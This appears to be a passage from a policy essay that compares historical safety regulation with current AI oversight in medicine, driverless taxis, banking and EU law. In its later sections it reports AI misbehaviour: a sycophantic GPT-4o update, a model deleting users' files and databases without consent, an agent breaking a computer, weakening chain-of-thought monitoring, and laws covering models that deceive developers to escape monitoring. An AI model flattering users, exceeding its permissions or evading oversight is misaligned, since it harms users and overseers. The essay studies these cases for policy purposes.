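These gaps depend heavily on what counts as effective. Counting drivers' licences would make the gap for cars much shorter, and counting the New York rules would reduce the gap for wiring to two years.

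### Why some rules came sooner

In the two quickest cases, businesses stood to lose money from accidents and had a way to prevent them. A fire insurer paid for each burnt mill and could refuse to cover the next one. Steamboat owners lost a boat when a boiler burst, but seldom paid for harm to passengers. Car makers lost no money when a driver died.

Accident records also had to build up before anyone could tell which precautions worked. Insurers collected many of these records. Marten, the chief engineer of a British boiler insurer, published a book of cases, *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, in 1872. But people rarely had figures for how much others used the technology. Nobody in 1838 knew how many miles steamboat passengers travelled, and economic historians worked out usable estimates only in the 1970s. Congress therefore could not have known that travel was becoming safer per mile.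 Existing surveys of AI have a similar gap, since they count adopters and not the decisions that AI makes.

Engineers had often written a standard before legislators wanted one. The electrical code, the ASME rules and the first car standards all began this way, so cities and agencies could adopt rules that people had already tried. Disasters mainly affected when laws passed. The explosion of the steamboat *Moselle* led Congress to enact a bill that the Senate had already passed, but the law was poor, and Congress took fourteen years to replace it.

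### Would earlier rules have saved lives?

Earlier adoption of strong safety rules would almost certainly have saved lives on steamboats. Explosions on the western rivers killed 1,557 people from 1839 to 1852, between the weak law of 1838 and the strong one of 1852. From 1853 to 1860, explosions were 63% below the projected trend. If the 1852 rules had applied from 1839 and had cut deaths by the same percentage, about 980 of those people would have lived. That estimate is probably too high, because the rules would have been harder to follow before doctor pumps and reliable glass water gauges became common around 1850. But in 1838 Congress could already have required pressure tests and stopped owners from paying their own inspectors.

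France set boiler standards in 1823, when it had only about 200 steam engines and none of its boilers had exploded. Britain already had thousands of engines in 1817, when Parliament rejected a standard for steamboats. Fressoz thinks having so many engines already in use made regulation much harder, because applying a rule to old boilers was impractical and exempting them would have been unfair to anyone who bought a new one.

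From 1828 a formula fixed the thickness of French boilers:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d is the diameter in centimetres and n is the working pressure in atmospheres. A typical boiler on the Mississippi was 42 inches (107 centimetres) across, and its iron was a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) thick. At the highest pressure that Congress allowed in 1852, n is about 8.5, and the formula requires iron about 17 millimetres thick for a boiler of that diameter.

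France's requirement for thick boiler walls did less good than one would expect. In the 1860s French boilers exploded about as often as British ones, and three times as often as those British insurers inspected. Wear and corrosion caused many explosions. The insurers checked for both inside the boiler, up to five times a year, while French mining engineers inspected only the outside, once a year. Industrialists in Mulhouse refused to strictly apply a rule that kept a safety valve locked, because nobody could check whether the valve had stuck. France dropped the thickness requirement in 1865.

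The French rules for gas lighting turned out much better. London gasworks stored gas in huge sacks and old beer barrels while Paris required guide rods and fireproof materials. London adopted similar supervision in 1872, half a century later. Even the thickness rule had one good side effect. It encouraged the French engineer Julien Belleville to develop a boiler that heated water in narrow tubes, so it needed less metal and was less likely to explode. The Royal Navy later bought it.

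Early rules can also protect a technology from its critics. In 1822 a huge gas tank in central Paris alarmed its wealthy neighbours, and the government was reluctant to pay its owner to take it down. The standards that followed made such tanks safer, but also legal in cities across France.

American electricians worried about the opposite mistake. In 1896, a delegate warned that high standards could stagnate the whole business, as he believed they had in London. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the electric light companies' association, objected on more practical grounds, saying, "We cannot make a rule today that will last for twenty years." He proposed a standing committee to keep revising the rules, which is roughly what happened. The code grew from 64 pages in 1897 to 901 in 2020.

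The case for starting early is therefore strongest for inspection, accident records and a way to revise the rules. Requiring a particular design early is riskier, but can still be worthwhile when the alternative is something improvised, such as a beer barrel.

### How far the comparison goes

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and federal regulators began to phase it out only in the 1970s. It damaged people's health without any visible accident. The harm from an AI system that wrongly refuses one loan application in fifty would be similarly hard to notice, because each applicant would see only one refusal. Leaded petrol is a better guide to this kind of harm than boiler explosions, which hurt people in one place, leave wreckage that investigators can examine, and sooner or later recur in similar boilers.

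Repetition matters too, because much of the learning came from fatal accidents. Learning this way is tolerable only if no single accident is too large to recover from.

The table also includes only cases in which effective rules eventually came, so their average gap would be a poor forecast. It would leave out any harm that nobody ever traced to its cause or that had no rule yet.

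## What would regulators of medicine, transport and finance still have to do?

Many AI systems are entering fields that already have a regulator, whereas Congress had to create an inspection service for steamboats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order recalls of unsafe cars, and examiners check how banks manage risk. These regulators have laws, staff and long experience of accidents. But many of their rules were written for products that do one thing and stay the same after they go on sale, while language models do many things and can change after release.

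The same five tasks recur in each field. Suppose a company sells software that scans hospital records and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. A regulator would have to do the following:

1. Define the permitted use. The software might advise a nurse, order a blood test or start antibiotics, and each carries a different risk.
2. Set the standard of evidence, including how many cases the software must catch, in how many hospitals, and who runs the tests.
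3. Decide which updates need approval. The company may retrain the software every few months, and each version could behave differently.
4. Divide the duties between developer and deployer. Either the company or the hospital has to check that the software works on that hospital's patients.
5. Enforce the rules, which takes some way of hearing about failures and the power to stop the software's use.

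### Medicine

Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's sepsis tool before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then checked its warnings against 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gave a warning | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
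| Tool gave no warning | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The tool missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already begun treating most of those. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Lowering the warning threshold would have caught more cases but caused more false alarms, and raising it would have done the reverse. Epic overhauled the tool in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, which left hospitals to do part of the work of making it accurate.

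No regulator had required a test like Michigan's. The FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis only in April 2024, and it came from a different company, Prenosis. A lot of hospital software falls outside the agency's authority. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, the 21st Century Cures Act excludes software for administration and patient records. It also excludes software that gives recommendations to doctors if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for them. It is hard to say whether a language model could meet that condition, because it can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

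By September 2026, the FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, none of which used a language model or any other generative AI, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the list does not yet mark devices built on foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, but that the agency has said it will look for ways to tag them.

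| Route to market | What the company must show | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | 1,553 |
| De Novo request | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk is safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Clinical evidence supports a high-risk device | 21 |

About 96% of the devices reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. The comparison covers intended use, technology and test performance, and usually requires no new clinical trial. This is sensible for the tenth program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. But a series of programs can each be cleared for resembling the one before, without anyone having tested whether patients do better. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) cites a review of 691 cleared devices, of which only 1.6% reported a randomised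 trial and 5.8% were later recalled. The recall figure doesn't show that trials would have caught the faults, and the newest devices had had little time to fail.

The first generative device won't have a close predecessor, so its maker will probably need a De Novo request, or premarket approval if the risk is high. A device authorized through De Novo can serve as the comparison for later ones, so the evidence the FDA accepts from the first company could set the standard for dozens of others. In March 2026 the agency gave "breakthrough" status to a generative application from RecovryAI that interacts directly with patients. The status gives a company more contact with reviewers and priority in the queue, but doesn't allow it to sell the product.

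Updates are a problem because the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time. If the company later makes a significant change, it generally has to apply again. Since 2022 the law has let companies instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test each one.

For example, a company whose software finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 94% of the nodules in a fixed set of 2,000 scans that the developers never use for training. If a version passes, the company can release it without a new application. If the company wants the software to find broken ribs as well, it has to apply again, because that is a new use.

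The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, Congress authorised them in 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance on AI devices in August 2025. Those six years were fast compared with boiler regulation. However, the method suits software with one measurable task better than it suits a medical chatbot. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model may not control when that model changes, and no fixed set of test questions covers everything a patient might ask.

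The FDA is still at an early stage in regulating medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A chatbot that rewrites an information leaflet in plain language would rank low on both scales, while software that orders drugs by itself would rank high on both. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea.

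*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that companies, patients and hospitals sent in hundreds of comments. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They're right that a small clinic can't audit a language model. But Epic's own tests of its sepsis tool had looked good, and a hospital had to use its own records to find out how the tool performed there. Some of the checking has to happen where patients are treated, regardless of who pays for it or who is liable when a tool fails.

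The FDA is also trying to gather evidence from devices in use. According to the agency, its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies ask it not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while they collect and share data on how their devices perform. MedTech Dive reports that the pilot has four participants. One, the London company Limbic, will offer cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone from an AI voice agent overseen by a clinician. The pilot can reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss, but it exposes patients to the risk that a review before sale is meant to reduce. It will also provide little evidence about safety unless the companies compare their patients with similar people who receive ordinary care.

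### Driverless taxis

The United States has never required federal approval of a car before it goes on sale. Under the system that began in 1966, the manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the government investigates and orders recalls if something goes wrong. States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has little evidence about a car before its release, so in June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until a 2025 amendment gave them five.

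Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, tested that order. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in 2024, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. Waymo, which had its own permits, kept operating. The suspension did far more damage than the fine, which was tiny for General Motors.

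Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel, and the company's own analysis found about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. A study it did with the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

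The figures can't yet show whether driverless taxis kill fewer people, because deaths are rare. If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is

P = e^(−λm)

To show with 95% confidence that it is safer than the average driver, a fleet would have to drive about 3/λ miles without a death, where λ is the human rate of deaths per mile. A fleet that was only as safe as the average driver would have a chance of about e⁻³, or 5%, of driving that far without one. The American rate in 2024 was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need about 252 million miles, twice Waymo's total, and more after any death. The national rate is also the wrong comparison for taxis that mostly drive on city streets.

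New software makes it harder to show that a self-driving car is safe, because miles driven by last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's. A regulator that required proof about deaths for each version would never approve one. It has to rely instead on injuries, which are common enough to count, and on tests of particular situations. An overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia.

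Britain chose to authorise self-driving vehicles before they go into general use. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, the vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or asleep. According to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, the company behind the vehicle is primarily responsible for driving offences, rather than the person in the seat.

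Parliament left most of the detail for later. The government's ten draft safety principles were open for comment until 9 September 2026, and full implementation is due in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS. Ministers had originally hoped for cars without safety drivers on the roads as soon as 2026, Auto Express reports. Some parts take effect before full implementation. Rules on permits for automated passenger services began on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles follow on 7 January 2027, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* notes.

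The British regulator still has to turn "careful and competent" driving into something an engineer can test. A careful driver slows down near a parked ice cream van in case a child runs out. A regulator could write a test for that situation, but there are thousands like it. A company that knew the tests could also train its cars to pass them without making the cars more careful in general.

### Banks and markets

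American bank regulators began much earlier. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of losing money or making bad decisions because a mathematical model is wrong or misused. Banks had to have people independent of a model's developers examine it before use, and then compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 4% do, the bank has to find out why. The regulators called this critical scrutiny "effective challenge" and wanted the reviewers to have enough standing inside the bank to force changes.

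On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring but is looser in several respects. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. Under the 2011 version, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year, but the timing can now vary with the model. The regulators also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

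A footnote then excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks' general risk management is supposed to cover them. About 30% of finance firms were using AI of some kind at the end of 2025, so many banks may already have the excluded tools. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems. That puts the regulators at about the same stage as the FDA.

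The case for the exclusion is reasonable for a chatbot that summarises contracts but weak for an AI agent that approves loans. The guidance concerns models that produce numerical estimates, and the chatbot has no default rate to check. Banks that applied the old procedures to it might create a lot of paperwork and do little for safety. With the loan agent, the bank can see which loans default and compare the results with its expectations, as it would with any other software. Existing law also covers part of this use, since American lenders have to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

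Banks often buy their models, and the guidance acknowledges that a vendor may keep the code and data secret. Under the guidance, the bank should still validate the model, which puts it in much the same position as a hospital with a sepsis tool. Each bank should also consider how its own models might fail together. But no bank can see whether its competitors depend on the same model, so only a regulator, or perhaps the vendor, can check for monoculture across the industry.

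The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-known case of automated systems making one another's errors worse. The joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the two American market regulators, traces it to a mutual fund company's order to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's software was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the software sell faster.

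At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and it regained most of the loss within about 20 minutes. An automatic five-second pause at the exchange in Chicago stopped the fall in futures. In that time enough buyers returned for prices to stabilise.

Regulators approved similar pauses for individual shares on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. At first, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 a system of moving price limits began to replace this rule. Under the new system, nearly 1,300 halts on 24 August 2015 made some investment funds harder to price, and the exchanges adjusted the rules again.

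This was much quicker than any of the historical cases, mainly because regulators could copy the market-wide pauses introduced in 1988, after the crash of the previous year. A pause also works when nobody knows the cause of the trouble. The joint report on the 2010 crash came out only that September, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. Other sectors could use the same principle before they understand how AI systems fail. A hospital could cap the dose that software may order without a nurse's approval, and a bank could limit how much an AI agent may lend in an hour. Such limits work best where stopping is safe, which is not the case for a car on a motorway or a ventilator in use.

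### The European Union's timetable

The EU's AI Act covers most of the five tasks for many sectors at once. It lists high-risk uses and requires risk management, good data, documentation and human oversight for each. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the law firm Cooley.

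Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates divide high-risk systems into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems, including those for biometrics, education and employment. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among them. The second is AI built into products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices.

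| | Became law | Original date | Current date | Time from law to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 40 months (originally 24) |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2024 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 48 months (originally 36) |
| Britain, self-driving vehicles | May 2024 | As soon as 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 37 to 43 months |

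The EU gave two main reasons: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. The EU passed the law before the standards were ready, whereas for boilers and wiring the standards usually come first.

At the pace recorded in the US Census series, the share of firms using AI would rise from 22% to about 35% during the 16 months of the first postponement. Only a few of those firms would have a high-risk use, and European firms may adopt AI at a different speed, but many systems will be in use before the rules take effect.

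Some high-risk systems may never have to meet the rules. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2032 that has never met them, if the first copy went on sale by November 2027. This exemption avoids the problem of applying a new rule to old equipment, as with British boilers, but it also gives companies a reason to keep an old design when a new one would be safer. The effect may be small for software that changes every few months, since any significant redesign ends the exemption.

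The amendment also uses the developer's stated purpose to decide whether an AI component performs a "safety function", which affects whether the component counts as high-risk. Components that only assist users or improve efficiency don't perform such a function. The EU will write the AI requirements for machinery into its separate law on machines, with the same deadline of 2 August 2028.

The EU can act quickly when a harm is obvious. The same amendment bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and sexual images of children. It cites the spread of "nudification" apps since legislators adopted the original Act in 2024. The ban needed no technical standard for accuracy, because it applies however accurate the system is.

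### Does regulation cost lives by slowing AI down?

Critics of regulation can accept that AI spreads slowly and blame regulators for the delay. If a tool would save lives, people it could have saved die during every year of review. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody knows which patients the tool would have saved, whereas the victims of a bad tool are visible. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait too long.

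Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA that let it hire more reviewers and decide faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is more than twice the highest estimate of the loss.

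*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the modelled scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because the cars replaced less safe human drivers while they improved. The result depends on people continuing to accept the cars after early crashes, and Cruise's history is a reason to doubt that they would.

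The harm from a delay also depends on how many people would have used the technology. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars covered 1% of that and had half the death rate of human drivers, they would prevent about 200 deaths a year, so reaching that point a year later would mean about 200 more deaths. The miles in Waymo's entire record up to September 2025 equal 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. At that scale, a delay directly causes almost no deaths, and it does harm mainly by postponing the time when the fleet is large.

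Waiting can save lives too. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence of its safety. The drug injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States. The drug studies show that faster decisions are usually worth it when reviewers still demand good evidence, but not that reviewers could accept less evidence.

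Regulation also probably doesn't explain most of the slow adoption. American finance firms use AI far more than hotels and restaurants, which face far fewer rules about software, and health care's use is slightly above the national average. This shows only that regulation isn't the main obstacle to ordinary use, because a bank may use AI freely for marketing while rules keep it out of lending decisions.

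Regulators probably do cause some of the delay for uses that need approval. Americans could take driverless taxis years before Britain had a law to authorise them. That is partly because Waymo is American and would have started at home anyway, but permissive states such as Arizona clearly helped. In medicine, it is harder to tell why the FDA hasn't authorised any generative device. The agency may be holding back good products, or companies may lack the evidence to apply, and it doesn't normally disclose pending applications. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want strict rules for high-risk uses, accept in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that worries about existing rules leading to "runaway bureaucracy" are credible.

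Defenders of regulation reply that approval people trust can speed adoption, which is why American aircraft makers lobbied for federal rules in the 1920s. CiTTi Magazine reports a similar argument from the British transport minister Lilian Greenwood, who says a permit system for driverless taxis gives companies the confidence to invest. She is defending her own policy, though, and her statement is not evidence that it works. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that rules for medical AI that are badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access, so at least one large business lobby thinks rules can be too weak as well as too strict.

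Better evidence comes from ordinary medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, the economist Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than the next one. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay. Approval times fell once the agency had published clear guidelines on the evidence it wanted. Stern measured how quickly the FDA approved devices, not how quickly hospitals used them, but the finding is directly relevant to generative AI devices because no company yet knows what evidence the agency will accept.

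California's treatment of Cruise and Waymo also offers some support. The state could take Cruise off the road without stopping Waymo because each company had its own permit and the authorities had crash reports to judge them by. Without such a system, the state might have banned every driverless taxi after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, or done nothing. This is a single case, though, and nobody can know what the state would have done.

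Much of the delay that critics complain about comes from unfinished work rather than strict standards. Adding reviewers shortened the wait for drugs, and publishing guidelines shortened it for devices. The EU's postponement shows the effect of leaving such work unfinished. Companies that sell hiring or credit software have 16 more months before the requirements apply, but they still can't be sure what compliance will involve, and people whose applications the software rejects must wait an extra 16 months for protection.

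## How are AI systems overseen once they are in use?

Even a strict approval process leaves some questions that can be answered only once a system is in use. Before release, a company tests its software on certain patients, documents or roads, but afterwards other people use it in other places. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, was used on hospital wards in Michigan after the company had run its own tests.

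A tool can also get worse even if no one changes it. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off that same sepsis tool in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the tool was raising spurious alerts. Engineers use the term data drift when the cases a system is used on come to differ from the cases it was trained on.

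Updates change a system that people are already using. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Once everyone had the new version, people noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Some failures are too rare to find in testing. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 100,000 cases. If customers then use the system ten million times a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor that compiles news reports, describes a released model that deleted customers' files and entire databases without their consent. OpenAI had warned of such risks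 beforehand, but a firm can't tell from a general warning how likely it is to lose its own database.

### How many cases does it take?

The calculation for deaths in driverless taxis works for any rare failure, with cases in place of miles. After n cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is ln 20 rounded, since e^(−x) falls to 5% when x = ln 20. Showing at that confidence level that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases if none fail, and more if any do.

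| Failures seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | One hospital, 20,000 cases a year | Fifty such hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 15 years | 3.6 months |
| 1 | 474,000 | 24 years | 5.7 months |
| 2 | 630,000 | 31 years | 7.6 months |

Slow diffusion therefore also slows learning. Suppose a country has 100 hospitals of this size, and they adopt a tool along the two curves described at the start, with a 20-year or a 4-year rise. If they pool their records and see no failures, they reach 300,000 cases after about three years on the slow curve and about 20 months on the fast one. If they don't pool them, a hospital that adopts the tool on the first day needs 15 years on either curve. Pooling matters much more than the speed of adoption. On the slow curve, only about 7 hospitals are using the tool when the evidence is complete, compared with 18 on the fast one, so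 fewer have to give it up if the evidence turns out badly.

All this assumes that the software stays the same. If the developer releases a new version every three months, and each version might fail differently, it takes 60 hospitals to finish the count before the next version arrives. Pooling can also hide a local fault, because a failure that occurs only with one hospital's scanners could be frequent there and still look negligible in the total. Somebody also has to notice each failure. A wrongly refused loan leaves almost no trace, whereas a missed sepsis case eventually shows up in the patient's records.

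Health organizations can pool data without handing over patients' files. The FDA's Sentinel system, launched in 2016 to watch for harm from drugs, sends the same query to insurers and health systems, which run it on their own records and return mostly summary results. A similar system could work for AI tools if hospitals recorded which software version they used for each patient.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

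Many rules rely on a person to check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. In experiments, these reviewers miss a large share of the errors.

In a study published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard risk categories, with suggestions from what the researchers presented as an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

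| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the best group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Almost a third of the suggestions were bad, which should have made the readers suspicious.

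Explanations from an AI system don't seem to stop people from being misled when its advice is wrong. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing trouble. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray the biased model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

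Reviewers may also get worse as the AI gets better, because people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Review can also fade away, as human checks of code began to do at the software company that had ordered a doubling of output.

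Yet people and AI can work well together when the work is divided carefully. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, which Kristina Lång and colleagues described in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, software sorted mammograms by risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest, whereas normally two read every scan. Screening with AI found 244 cancers and ordinary screening found 203, in groups of nearly equal size, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. This arrangement concentrated human attention on the scans rated riskiest, unlike asking a busy clinician to approve a long series of outputs that are nearly always right.

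The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. It sets no minimum for how many errors those people must catch. A deployer could measure this the way airports do, by inserting known errors and recording whether reviewers notice them. Airports test their screeners with images of fake weapons in baggage scans. Before relying on a reviewer, a bank could add 100 loan decisions it knows to be wrong to the reviewer's queue. A reviewer who caught only 45 of them would be a weak safeguard. A hospital using this method would have to remove the planted cases before anyone treated a patient based on them.

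### Incident reports and databases

Unless reviewers have somewhere to report the errors they catch, nobody else may learn from them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep collecting performance data after sale and to report serious incidents to national authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report any serious incident. These duties will have little effect until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

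Until then, much of what the public knows comes from databases that volunteers and researchers compile. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects news reports and groups them into numbered incidents. People can use these databases to learn what can go wrong, but not how often it does, because the databases cover only published incidents and don't record how many people used the system without trouble.

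Counts of publicly reported AI incidents can be biased by how much each company discloses. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation group METR had an AI agent search public documents for cases of agents misbehaving, mostly in real use. It found 24, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, most likely because Anthropic publishes more. Ranking companies by such a count would penalize the one that disclosed most.

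News reports also lack the details needed to find a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system until the computer stopped working. To learn why, an investigator needs the log of the agent's commands and, if it exists, its chain of thought (the notes in which a model reasons about its task). The developer or the deployer usually holds both. These notes are becoming less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

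*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents. Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Those who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally escape a penalty. These protections give pilots a reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw. A company has a reason to look less hard for AI failures if it has to report them to the agency that can fine it, or if its reports can become evidence in a lawsuit.

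### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the main laws on reporting AI incidents are three state laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the reporting deadlines under California's SB 53, and a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft gives those under Illinois's SB 315. The EU has a separate code for developers of general-purpose models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives its deadlines.

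| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only for some systems, before sale |
| EU code, general-purpose models | 15 days | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | – |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if harm is imminent | No |
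| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | – | No |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Every year from 2028 |

The definition of an incident matters more than whether developers have 72 hours or 15 days to report one. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A diagnostic tool's failure to detect two thirds of sepsis cases would be very unlikely to count as a critical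 safety incident, however many hospitals use the tool.

The public won't read most of the reports either. California exempts them from its public records law, according to the bill text published by CalMatters, although the state is to publish an anonymised summary each year. Confidentiality may make companies franker, but it also prevents others, such as a hospital in Ohio, from learning what went wrong in California.

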